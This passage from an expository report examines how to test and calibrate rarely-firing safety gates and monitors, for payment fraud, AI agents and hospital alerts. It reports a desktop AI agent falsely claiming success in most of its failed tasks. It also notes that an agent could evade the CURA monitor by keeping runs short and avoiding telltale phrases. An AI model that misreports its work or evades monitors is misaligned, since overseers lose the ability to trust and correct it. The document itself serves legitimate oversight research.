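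A heavy workload may also make each review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability falls to as low as 0.2. At that level, the payments firm's threshold would be 1 in 400 even without a charge for time. The simulation assumes this decline, so evidence that reviewers tire has to come from experiments on people.

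The paper tests a range of thresholds on 125 hand-labelled agent actions and picks two, the one with the lowest expected cost and the one with the fewest false alarms among those with no misses. The second is less safe than it sounds, because even if the guard missed none of the 83 actions labelled as needing approval or blocking, its true miss rate on similar actions could be as high as 3.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The dataset also deliberately includes many hard cases, and a quarter of its actions are labelled "blocked". A threshold that minimises expected cost on this dataset could be badly wrong where only one action in a million is dangerous.

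### Conformal thresholds

A firm may not know the probability of theft at each score, but it will have plenty of scores from honest payments. Conformal prediction uses such scores to limit false triggers without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. The firm chooses a permitted false-positive rate α and collects *n* scores from honest payments that it didn't use to train the model. It sorts them from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position

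⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and α at 1%, that is the 990th score, and the gate fires on anything above it.

The probability that a new honest payment sets off the gate is then at most α. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that this guarantee requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in customers' habits every December would break this assumption, although weighted versions of the method can allow for some kinds of drift.

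The guarantee also applies only to the average over all honest payments. A gate with a 1% false-positive rate overall might still stop 30% of house purchases. The rate generally can't be guaranteed for every kind of payment without further assumptions.

A very low target false-positive rate requires a lot of data. If α is below 1/(*n* + 1), the formula requires a score beyond the highest one in the sample. By convention the threshold is then infinite, so the gate never fires and trivially satisfies the guarantee. To get a finite threshold for a rate of one in a million, the payments firm needs 999,999 honest payments, or 100 days of data. Its threshold would then be the highest score in the sample, which depends largely on chance. The real false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of being more than three times the target.

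None of this limits misses. To limit them, the firm would have to calibrate on thefts instead. A 10% limit would need at least nine thefts, which would take about two and a half years to accumulate, and thieves may have changed their methods by then.

### Extreme-value fits

Extreme-value statistics can estimate a threshold beyond the highest score in the data. The firm picks a fairly high score *u* and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the scores above it. The estimated probability that an honest payment scores above *y* is

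P(*S* > *y*) ≈ P(*S* > *u*) × (1 + ξ(*y* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets how slowly it thins out.

The threshold depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 1% of honest payments score above 50 and σ is 5. The threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a million is 80 if ξ is −0.1, 96 if ξ is 0, and 126 if ξ is 0.1. If scores end at 100, no payment can reach a threshold of 126. One day's payments would include only 100 scores above 50, so an estimate of ξ based on them could easily be off by 0.1.

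Pasche and colleagues warn that the fitted curve can underestimate the true threshold in small samples. They therefore use the upper end of a confidence interval and divide the permitted error between the interval and the tail. In their flood-forecasting application, this method gives a finite upper limit for river flow where the ordinary conformal method gives an infinite one or covers too few floods.

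Setting a higher threshold for a gate calibrated on honest payments reduces false triggers but lets more thefts through, so erring upwards is not as clearly cautious as it is with the height of a flood wall.

Both methods describe only cases like those in the calibration data. Suppose criminals start using cloned voices to persuade customers to send the money themselves. The device, login and password would all be genuine, and the payment might score 12. A conformal guarantee wouldn't apply because the new payments come from a different source. An extreme-value fit wouldn't help either, because it extends the tail of honest payments' scores, and even a million more honest payments wouldn't show where this kind of theft would score.

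### AEGIS: a conformal trigger with a cap

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), which is unrelated to the AEGIS 2.0 benchmark, tested a conformal trigger on simulated robot arms. A small AI model controls the arm while a probe reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the task will fail. If the estimate crosses the threshold, a larger model takes over. No person is involved, but deciding when to escalate is much the same problem.

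Chen calibrated the threshold on runs that wouldn't fail, aiming for a false-trigger rate of 10% per step. The rate per run can be much higher. If a run had 80 independent steps, it would almost certainly have at least one false trigger. Steps in a real run are correlated, which makes the per-run rate harder to predict, so Chen doesn't claim a guarantee for whole runs.

AEGIS also can't fire during the first 20% of a run, because an unnecessary takeover can ruin a task that would have succeeded. The number of firings can't exceed 5% of the number of steps, or five in a 100-step run. But each firing puts the larger model in charge for at least 30 steps, so the larger model controlled 38% of all steps, and by that measure the gate is in regular use.

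The small model failed 646 of 700 runs on its own. AEGIS rescued 65 of them, or 10.1%, compared with 30 for takeovers that didn't use the probe and 33 for takeovers at random moments. It also spoiled 10 of the 54 runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Repeated runs of the simulator can give different results, and when Chen resampled them, the median advantage over takeovers that didn't use the probe fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5. So the timing seems to help modestly.

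Not all of the other 581 failures were misses by the trigger, since the larger model often fails too. Running the larger model from start to finish rescued 31.9% of the failed runs, about three times as many as AEGIS did.

A strict cap would be risky for the payments gate because a thief could use up the day's allowance with decoy payments and then empty an account. The charge λ is safer because a dangerous enough case can always exceed it.

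### CURA: a certificate for false alarms

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for an AI agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 benchmark tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use for triggering escalation.

CURA instead scores the agent's behaviour at every step, using signals such as how much text it writes and how often it uses phrases like "not working". It keeps a running total,

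*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5),

where *S*ₜ is the score at step *t*. Brief trouble fades from the total, while prolonged trouble builds up until it reaches the threshold and sets off the alarm.

Kumar and colleagues choose the threshold by starting high and working down, testing each candidate on successful runs not used for fitting. They stop when they can no longer show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the permitted limit. Unlike the AEGIS rate, this limit applies to whole runs.

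| Permitted false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures detected | Failures missed | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 71.8% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 57.7% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 19 steps |

At the 10% setting, the threshold for the running total is 16.97. The 10% is the largest share of successful runs that the researchers would allow the monitor to interrupt, not a score or a probability of failure. Only 42.3% of failed runs reached the threshold, and the rate was slightly lower on fresh data, at 41%. The certificate does not cover the failures that the monitor misses, so a monitor that never fired would also satisfy it.

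CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but none in document and media-player tasks, where it typically failed quickly and confidently. Kumar and colleagues warn that an agent trying to evade the monitor could keep its runs short and avoid the telltale phrases.

The 10% setting, whose actual false-alarm rate is 6.6%, suits an agent that fails one task in five, since about 61% of the alarms would be genuine. At the payments firm, the same rate would produce 660 false alarms a day. Certifying a false-alarm rate of one in a million by this method would take about three million legitimate payments without a false alarm, or roughly 300 days of data.

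The firm would also have to avoid changing the system in the meantime. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one but kept the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

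## Experiments that switch the gate off

A removal experiment, also called an ablation, runs the same system on the same cases with and without one component. Suppose the payments firm replayed a week of payments with its gate switched off. A week has about 70,000 payments, and more than nine weeks in ten have no theft. In a week without theft, the two runs would look identical apart from a few false triggers, so the firm would learn almost nothing about whether to keep the gate. A removal experiment can test a reserve gate only if the cases include demands (cases where the gate is needed) and somebody records whether the gate fired.

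### The gates in DeXposure-Claw

Shu and colleagues removed gates from DeXposure-Claw, their system for supervising credit risk in decentralised finance. Each week the system forecasts how exposed lending and trading programs, called protocols, will be to one another over the next 12 weeks. It raises an alert when a forecast statistic, such as the concentration of exposures, is more than two standard deviations from its recent average. A language model or a set of fixed rules then drafts tickets. In the experiments, the two most severe kinds of ticket, Recommend-Reduce and Contingency, count as interventions.

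Both gates test the quality of the evidence, one by the health of the week's data (threshold 0.7) and the other by the average confidence in the alerts (threshold 0.6). Neither measures how severe the danger is, so a wrong recommendation can pass if the data look good. For the week of 28 April 2025, the gated language-model version recommended reducing exposure to the three largest protocols, citing a simulated failure that would destroy 22% of the system's exposures. None of the three was among the protocols that later lost the most. Five weeks earlier, it had made the same recommendation about three large protocols, including two of these, and had been right about all three.

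The only severity threshold is in the language model's instructions, which allow it to recommend a reduction only if it gives a protocol a risk score of at least 0.75. No experiment removed that instruction.

The rule-based version contains both gates, since the ablations in the paper's appendix remove them from it one at a time. For the language model, Shu and colleagues compare versions with and without a "safety gate" but don't specify which checks this gate contains.

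### Results on ordinary data

The ordinary data cover 29 weeks of 2025. An intervention against a protocol counts as false if the protocol isn't among the 5% that lose the most exposure, in dollars, over the next four weeks.

With Claude Opus 4.7 as the language model, adding the gate reduced the number of weeks with interventions from 17 to 16 and the false-intervention rate from .448 to .437. The 95% intervals for the two rates, .29 to .60 and .28 to .59, overlap almost entirely. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate fell from .379 to .374, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from .155 to .190. These results give no sign that the gate made the language model's interventions more accurate.

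With both gates on, the rule-based version never intervened. Removing the data-health gate changed nothing, but removing the confidence gate caused it to intervene, with a false-intervention rate of .429. Shu and colleagues conclude that the system depends on the confidence gate and that the data-health gate is a reserve.

The formula for confidence suggests that the confidence gate may never open. Confidence in an alert is

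*C* = *D* × 1/(1 + *V*) × 1/(1 + log(1 + *h*)),

where *D* is the data-health score, *V* measures how much simulated forecasts disagree, and *h* is how many weeks ahead the forecast looks. In the best possible case, *D* is 1, *V* is 0 and *h* is 1. With natural logarithms, *C* is then 0.59, just below the threshold of 0.6, so the gate would block every intervention for ever. Shu and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. With base 10, a one-week alert could reach 0.77, but a four-week alert could reach only 0.59, so the gate would open only when short-range alerts dominated.

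A gate that never opens blocks every intervention, which would explain why the rule-based version made none. The gated language-model version intervened in 16 weeks, so it can't be using the same threshold with natural logarithms.

The formula gives another reason why removing the data-health gate had no effect. Because *D* multiplies everything else, a data-health score below 0.7 keeps *C* below 0.54 even with base-10 logarithms. So whenever there are alerts and the data-health gate fires, the confidence gate blocks interventions too. As long as the confidence gate is on, removing the data-health gate can't change the number of interventions on any data.

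### Results on degraded data

To test the data-health gate separately, Shu and colleagues switched off the confidence gate in the rule-based version and damaged the 2025 data by hiding links between protocols, corrupting the data describing each protocol, or both.

| Damage | Average health score | Gate off: interventions (false rate) | Gate on: interventions (false rate) | Weeks in safe mode, gate on |
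|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of links and protocol data ("extreme") | 0.587 | 57 (.510) | 0 (undefined) | All |
| 90% of links only | 0.637 | 58 (.441) | 0 (undefined) | All |
| 90% of protocol data only | 0.755 | 5 (.267) | 5 (.267) | None |
| 80% of links and protocol data ("severe") | 0.751 | 24 (.541) | 25 (.400) | None |

Under extreme damage, the gate cut interventions from 57 to 0. Under severe damage, it didn't fire in any week, so it can't have caused the fall in the false-intervention rate from .541 to .400. Shu and colleagues still include the .400 in the range of results they credit to the gate. The difference probably comes from random variation between runs, perhaps because they hid different links. Results also varied under extreme damage, where two runs with different thresholds both spent every week in safe mode, but 54.5% of the protocols named in tickets were correct in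 one and 51.0% in the other.

Because the gate averages four health checks, it can miss the complete failure of one. If one check falls to 0 and the others stay at 1, the score is 0.75 and the gate does not trigger. Completely stale data would therefore not trigger it if the other three checks stayed at 1. Raising the threshold to 0.85, which put the system in safe mode under all four kinds of damage, fixes this. Using the lowest of the four scores instead of the average would also fix it, but might cause more false triggers.

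Cutting interventions to zero isn't necessarily an improvement, because a gate that blocks everything also blocks needed action. Without the gate, 49% of the intervention targets under extreme damage really were among the hardest-hit protocols. If a false intervention costs *F* and a justified one is worth *B*, blocking them all is better on average only if

0.51*F* > 0.49*B*,

so *F* must be at least 96% of *B*. When only the links were missing, *F* would have to be at least 127% of *B*. The experiments measured neither quantity, and a gate that was permanently stuck shut would have scored just as well.

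### Whether the gates limit over-intervention

The main results table treats the false-intervention rate as undefined when there are no interventions, but the appendix records it as .000, which gives a system that never intervenes a perfect score on that measure.

The same convention seems to lower the headline rates for the language model. Shu and colleagues describe these as averages over the 29 weeks, and the ungated version's rate of .448 matches 13/29, which suggests that they counted each week without an intervention as zero. If so, the average rate was 13/17, or 76%, in the 17 weeks when the ungated version intervened, and about 79% in the 16 weeks when the gated version did. The rates for the rule-based version don't fit this pattern, so they may not be comparable.

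Shu and colleagues argue that the gates, rather than the choice of language model, limit over-intervention. This holds for the rule-based version, where the limit is zero, but not for the language model on ordinary data, where the published rate is still .437 with the gate on. Replacing Opus with Gemini reduced that rate to .190, a much larger change than any the gate produced. However, Gemini also intervened less often, which would by itself lower the average if weeks without an intervention count as zero.

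It's reasonable to call the data-health gate a reserve, since it does nothing on ordinary data and stops interventions when the data are bad enough. But in the full rule-based system it backs up the confidence gate, so removing it would matter only if the confidence gate failed or was switched off.

The experiments also don't show how the gates perform in a real crisis. The 2025 data contain no event comparable to the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Shu and colleagues ran the rule-based version on three earlier crises, including FTX, and report no false interventions, but they don't report how many interventions it made. If the confidence gate blocked them all, the system would have recommended nothing stronger than an investigation during those crises.

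### Checks removed from other systems

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports a removal experiment on another system, a release gate for a marketing chatbot. The gate tests each new build on five measures and rejects the build outright if any measure falls far below its target. In 38 test runs it rejected two builds, both because too few answers cited evidence. Without the citation check, it would have approved both.

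This check looks valuable, but the evidence for it is only two events, or effectively one if both builds had the same underlying fault. Severe failures occurred in 5% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 18%. Maiorano cites the ablation to confirm that the builds were severe regressions, but removing a check can only show which check rejected them. Showing that they would have harmed users requires separate evidence, such as a review by people who don't know what the gate decided.

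Removing a check had little effect in *HRGuard*, a guard against people who use AI to manipulate a partner or commit romance fraud. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, give each turn of a conversation a risk score. The guard can fire because one turn scores at least 5, because a running total reaches 6, or because it detects a severe pattern such as an emotional appeal for money. They estimated how often it would fire with only some of these triggers active:

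| Active triggers | Conversations stopped (Llama 3.2 3B) | Conversations stopped (DeepSeek v4 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Turn score only | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Running total only | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Severe patterns only | 45.5% | 43.7% |

Half of the 1,000 test conversations involve a manipulator, so this is a working gate, but most of its triggers are redundant on this data. Part of the redundancy comes from how the running total is calculated. The total is 85% of its previous value plus the current turn's score, and it can't fall below zero, so any turn that scores 6 also brings the total to at least 6. The manipulators' turns typically scored 13 to 15, far above either threshold.

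Tan and colleagues designed the running total to catch slow manipulation, where no single turn is alarming. Conversations in which every turn scores 2 or 3 would test it properly. The table is also approximate, because the team applied each rule to saved scores instead of rerunning the conversations.

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, tested a gate that escalates far more often than a reserve gate should. The gate decides whether software may repair a fault in a large web application or must call an engineer. With the full system, 11.2% of decisions led to false repairs, which failed or made things worse. Removing the risk filter raised this to 20.1%, but it also cut escalation from 36.5% of decisions to 3.8%. A system that passes a third of its cases to engineers will make fewer false repairs even if it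 picks those cases at random.

Dai and colleagues adjusted several methods so that each escalated about 34% of cases, which let them compare the quality of escalation separately from its quantity. Their system then had a false-repair rate of 11.4%, compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. One of the others, the same system with a fixed escalation threshold, had a rate of 14.1%, so adapting the threshold to the situation seems to help.

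This comparison didn't include the version without a risk filter, but a rough estimate is possible. If that version escalated a random 34.5% of cases, its false-repair rate would fall from 20.1% to about 13.7%. So around three-quarters of the improvement from 20.1% to 11.4% could come from escalating more cases, and the rest from choosing better cases to escalate and safer repairs.

### Why removing a gate may change nothing

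A null result can have at least five causes, which call for different decisions. If the gate is broken, the firm should repair it. If it duplicates another check, the firm might remove it. If no case in the test needed the gate, the firm should test it again on harder cases.

| Cause of the null result | Extra measurement |
|---|---|
| The data contained no demand | Count demands from a source independent of the gate, or add artificial ones |
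| Another check did the same work | Remove both checks together |
| The reviewer agreed with the system | Record each firing and decision, and ask a second reviewer who can't see the system's recommendation |
| The metric couldn't detect the change | Measure delay, severity, accountability and harm to wrongly stopped users |
| The gate was dead | Send a test case through the whole gate and check that the action stops |

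Counting demands independently also reveals a badly placed threshold. In the severe-damage experiment, the health score stayed above the threshold, but the researchers knew they had hidden 80% of the links.

Testing two gates for redundancy takes four runs: both on, each one off in turn, and both off. If results get worse only when both are off, each gate covers for the other. On ordinary data, Shu and colleagues report every combination except both gates off. Their confidence gate blocked every intervention when it was on, so turning off the data-health gate could change the results only if the confidence gate was off too. Redundancy is sometimes visible without removing anything. Maiorano merged the scores for task success and helpfulness after finding that they ranked all 38 runs identically because they relied on the same detection logic.

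Reviewer agreement is harder to interpret. If the payments officer releases every payment the gate holds, comparing final decisions with the gate on and off shows no effect. The officer may be right each time, in which case the threshold is probably too low, or may be approving payments without reading them. A second opinion from someone who doesn't know what the system recommended can help distinguish these cases, especially if the firm includes some payments it knows are fraudulent.

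A metric can miss a change in something it doesn't measure. Maiorano had a language model judge the chatbot's responses and found that it agreed with the release gate only slightly more than expected by chance (κ = 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model was given only the text, so it couldn't detect when a response was slow or when the system had sent a request to the wrong component. An ablation scored by that model alone might have shown no benefit from checking for either problem.

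In HRGuard's main tests, conversations with potential victims bypass the gate, so by design it never wrongly blocks them. When Tan and colleagues removed the bypass, the gate blocked 7.6% of victims' conversations with Llama 3.2 3B and 5.2% with DeepSeek v4 Pro.

In HRGuard, the gate also appeared to have no effect with one language model, Qwen2.5-14B. The system helped 79.4% of manipulators without the gate and 79.6% with the version that checks the AI's replies. Tan and colleagues suggest that the transcripts or the scoring process may be responsible. The firing rates suggest that the fault came after the gate fired. Across the models, the gate fired on an average of 48.5% of conversations. It normally skips the half that involve victims, so seven models could contribute at most 43.75 percentage points to an average over all eight. If the average includes Qwen2.5-14B, the gate must have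 fired often on that model too, yet its refusals didn't show up in the final results. A log of firings would make this gate appear to work, so a test has to check that the action stopped.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection deliberately creates demands on the gate. The payments firm could build a test copy of its system and feed it simulated thefts, including ones that use decoy payments, stolen devices or slow withdrawals. Because the firm created the thefts, it would know which ones the gate missed.

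Dai and colleagues injected 11 kinds of fault, including network delays, disk read and write problems, and crashed components, into a train-booking application with 41 services. They tried each possible repair in an isolated copy of the application and restored the copy afterwards. These trials show what would have happened if the gate had allowed a repair it blocked, which records of a live system can't show.

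In another test, the gate received bad information from the rest of the system and became less reliable, but did not fail completely. Replacing 10% of the diagnoses with random ones raised the false-repair rate from 11.2% to 12.8%, and replacing 30% raised it to 15.1%.

Injecting faults at several strengths shows where a gate starts to fire. In DeXposure-Claw, the average health score stayed above the threshold when 80% of the links and protocol data were damaged, but was below it at 90%. Damaging 90% of the protocol data alone did not trigger the gate, while hiding 90% of the links alone triggered it every week. A single test at extreme strength would have missed this blind spot.

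Fault injection tests only the faults that people choose. Each fault injected into the train-booking application affected a single service, but a real outage may have several causes at once. If the payments firm invents thefts that resemble past ones, the gate will probably perform better in the test than against a new method of theft. Injected faults also can't show how often real demands occur. If half of the test payments are thefts, a far larger share of alarms will be genuine than in normal operation.

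### Replaying logs recorded with the gate open

Another approach is to record a system while its gate lets everything through, then calculate what a stricter gate would have done. One log can be used to test many thresholds, and it contains the real mix of cases. However, it is hard to work out what would have happened after the gate intervened.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, compared such predictions with live results. In their main experiment, an AI agent runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, while a second model scores the risk of each command. Harm means that the agent executed a command that broke the sandbox's rules. They divide the recorded episodes into three cases:

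- If no command reaches the new threshold, the recorded outcome stands.
- If the new gate would have ended the episode, the log shows any harm before that point. The operator must specify what to assume afterwards, for example that the task failed and no more harm occurred.
- If the new gate would have refused a command but let the agent continue, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

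Replay alone worked fairly well for gates that end the episode. In one test, it predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, and harm occurred in 3.0% when the researchers ran the gate live.

Gates that refuse a command and let the agent try again are harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues evaluated two of them using a log of 7,200 episodes. They had saved a copy of the sandbox before each high-risk command, so they could restart the blocked episodes from that point and see what the agent did after a refusal.

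| Method | Harm with the looser gate (blocks in 14% of episodes) | Harm with the stricter gate (blocks in 41% of episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log, treating each refusal as the end | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Log plus restarted episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The log alone wasn't enough to decide on either gate. With the restarted episodes, they approved the stricter gate and rejected the looser one, and the live tests led to the same decisions. With the log already collected, the restarts needed 15% of the agent calls that testing both gates live required.

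Treating each refusal as the end of the episode made both gates look safer than they were. The payments firm could easily make this mistake. If the gate holds a payment of €48,000, the thief may try again with ten payments of €4,800, and a log recorded with the gate open wouldn't contain those attempts. The firm also can't restart a thief from a saved copy, so it should treat the result of a replay as a range.

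The log also has to record when harm happened. In another test, Zhao and colleagues showed that a gate kept harm to at most 6.4% of episodes when the log recorded harm at every step. When it recorded only whether harm had occurred, they couldn't tell whether the gate would have acted in time, and the lowest limit they could establish was 15.9%.

Replay assumes that nothing else changes and that nobody acts differently because they expect the gate. An agent told about the gate abandoned tasks more often than the log predicted. A new language model caused a bigger problem. It reproduced none of 99 recorded episodes, so the old log couldn't be used to determine what it would do in any of them. Thieves who learn of a threshold may also behave differently.

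A log recorded with a strict gate doesn't include what would have happened to the cases the gate stopped, so Zhao and colleagues recommend recording with the most permissive gate that is safe. Analysts can then use the log to work out much of what a stricter gate would do. For the payments firm, the safety condition rules out releasing every suspicious payment merely to improve its data.

### Keeping a shadow log

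A shadow log records the decisions of a gate that has no power to enforce them. Unlike a replay, it records each decision as it happens, with the model and data the system had at that moment.

The payments firm could keep its live gate at 95 and run a shadow gate at 60. Payments that score between 60 and 95 would go out as usual, and the firm could later check which of them customers reported as theft. This would show how many more alarms a threshold of 60 would cause and how many more thefts it might catch. The live gate would still protect against the highest-scoring payments.

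The firm could estimate the number of false triggers in a few weeks, but with one theft every 100 days on average, it would need years to learn much about misses. A shadow log also doesn't test whether the hold works, or whether the officer answers the telephone and makes good decisions.

The log must include the cases that the gate does not escalate. Otherwise, an empty log could mean either that nothing crossed the threshold or that the shadow gate had crashed. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two in software that maintains an AI coding agent's long-term memory. Each component starts every run by writing a short record called a heartbeat. At the start of the next session, a health check looks for missing heartbeats and reports any component that should have run but didn't.

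In about two months, the software recorded 78,933 runs and 85 failures, 84 of them in the first three weeks. Helwig reports that none of the failures was silent. But a component can crash before it writes a heartbeat, the store that holds heartbeats can fail, and a fault during a session goes unreported until the next check. A heartbeat also shows only that a gate ran, so the payments firm would still need test payments to find out whether its gate can stop a payment.

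The same software decides when to interrupt the agent with a warning, for example when the agent is about to rebuild something that already exists. For ten days Helwig logged every prompt and every decision to warn or not, and found no false warnings. The gate was live, so this wasn't a shadow log. Finding no false warnings also doesn't show how many useful ones the gate failed to give.

The record also could not show whether the warnings worked. In three consecutive sessions before Helwig introduced them, the agent proposed building the same subsystem, which already existed. It stopped afterward, but a new rule to consult an inventory took effect at about the same time, and the project had no control group. Helwig has published a preregistered ablation protocol (a plan fixed before the experiment) that other teams can use to separate such effects.

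Preregistration is especially useful for a gate that rarely fires, because a handful of events can support almost any conclusion if the researcher picks the metric after seeing them. Zhao and colleagues fixed the sample, the analysis and the acceptable error in advance for eight of their nine registered runs. In three, they also froze their predictions before looking at the live results. Before it opens the shadow log, the payments firm could likewise decide what counts as a theft, how long to wait for customers to report one, and how many extra alarms to accept for each theft caught.

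## Records of deployed systems that rarely intervene

Hospitals, stock exchanges and air forces have run safeguards comparable to the payments gate for years, so they have the long records that a single firm would lack. Hospitals have the most data because thousands of patients a year get ill enough to set off an alarm.

### Hospital response teams and the MERIT trial

A patient on an ordinary ward can get worse for hours before anyone acts. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid-response team with intensive-care skills that comes to the bedside when a patient meets set criteria. Australian hospitals, which introduced the idea in the early 1990s, call it a medical emergency team.

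*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. A nurse or doctor had to notice that a patient met the criteria and then call the team. Over six months, the hospitals with the new team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.64).

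The trial was too small to settle the question. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reports that the investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction. But the events were rarer, and the hospitals differed more, than expected. The investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

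Differences between hospitals matter because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital has *m* admissions and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same hospital, each hospital is worth only

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent patients. If ρ were just 0.001, 10,000 admissions would be worth about 900 patients, and a million admissions would be worth about 1,000. A trial like this gains power from more hospitals, but hardly any from more patients in each. The hospitals in MERIT varied enormously. In the two months before the trial's teams started, the combined event rate ranged from 0.58 per 1,000 admissions in one hospital to 19.83 in another, according to Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), in *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*.

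The null result may also reflect staff's failure to call the team. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. If they called at the same rate for all patients in danger, the team could have reduced events by 30% overall only by preventing every event among the patients it saw. The true rate was probably higher, because the 30% figure leaves out patients who recovered on the ward after a call.

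Staff elsewhere have called such teams far more often. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients at one hospital, which spent 12 months preparing its staff, compared with four months in MERIT. The hospital had lower long-term mortality after surgery, but a study of one hospital can't separate the team's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

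MERIT counted unplanned intensive-care admissions as failures, and they were by far the most common event. But a team that spots a dying patient may send that patient straight to intensive care, so a successful call could be counted as a failure.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that hospitals with more events at the start improved more after introducing a team. Each extra initial event per 1,000 admissions was associated with a further fall of 0.59. Teams may help the worst hospitals most, but a hospital that has had two unusually bad months will probably improve anyway, and the control hospitals showed an equally steep pattern for cardiac arrests without a new team.

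### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied an automated trigger at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. The Advance Alert Monitor calculates each ward patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory tests and medical history. It fires when the estimated risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8%. (Deterioration here means an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward of a patient who wanted resuscitation.)

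An alert goes first to a remote nurse, who checks the patient's records and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the physician. Ward staff never see the unscreened alerts, which spares them most of the false ones.

At this threshold, the monitor produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and detects 49% of deteriorations. About 8% of eligible hospitalisations reached the threshold during the study, so the safeguard was in regular use.

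Kaiser Permanente introduced the system at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues then calculated scores retrospectively for every hospital, including those not yet using the system. This gave them the equivalent of a shadow log, so they could compare patients whose alerts led to a response with patients who would have triggered an alert if the system had been running.

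| | Alert led to a response | Alert would have fired |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Deaths within 30 days | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

After adjustment for severity of illness, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system on (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients.

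Pooling data from 19 hospitals made it possible to measure such a small difference. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 16% with 80% power takes about 1,450 alerts before the change and as many after it. The average Kaiser hospital had around 650 alerts a year, so it would have needed more than four years, during which staff, treatments and patients would all have changed. Together, the 19 hospitals had enough alerts in about three months. The staggered start also let the researchers compare each hospital with itself, which largely avoids the problem that weakened MERIT.

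The study can't show which part of the programme saved lives, because the programme combined a score, remote nurses, dedicated response nurses, staff training and new procedures for end-of-life care. The researchers looked for changes in how often staff measured vital signs and what treatments they gave, and found none large enough to explain the result. They couldn't rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

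Among patients who never reached the threshold, mortality was only 3% lower, with a confidence interval that included no change. This is some evidence against a general improvement in care, which should have lowered their mortality too. It also suggests that staff didn't neglect these patients to attend to alerts. The comparison doesn't rule out a cultural change that helped only the sickest patients.

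Random assignment determined the order of only the first three hospitals, and practical considerations determined the rest. The analysis also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up stopped when the study did, this would slightly favour the programme, because every alert in the final month came from a hospital where the system was on. Those alerts made up about one in fifteen of the intervention group, too few to account for most of the effect.

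### Newer trials and reviews

Large studies from 2025 and 2026 also report fewer deaths. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial by Sarah Rossetti and colleagues of CONCERN, which estimates risk from patterns in what nurses record. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* covers SCREEN, a trial of alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes an evaluation at 11 hospitals of the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial risk score.

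| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN (2025) | 74 hospital units, with the score assigned at random; about 60,000 admissions | 0.55% of patients died in hospital with the score, 0.95% without |
| SCREEN (2025) | 45 wards in Saudi Arabia that switched on alerts in random order; 60,055 patients | Risk of death in hospital within 90 days 15% lower with alerts |
| RWJBarnabas (2026) | 11 hospitals before and after introducing the score; 23,132 high-risk patients | Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% |

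In CONCERN, the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care rose by 25%. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* attributes this to timely escalation, which is plausible because fewer patients died. Under MERIT's combined outcome, those transfers would have counted against the system.

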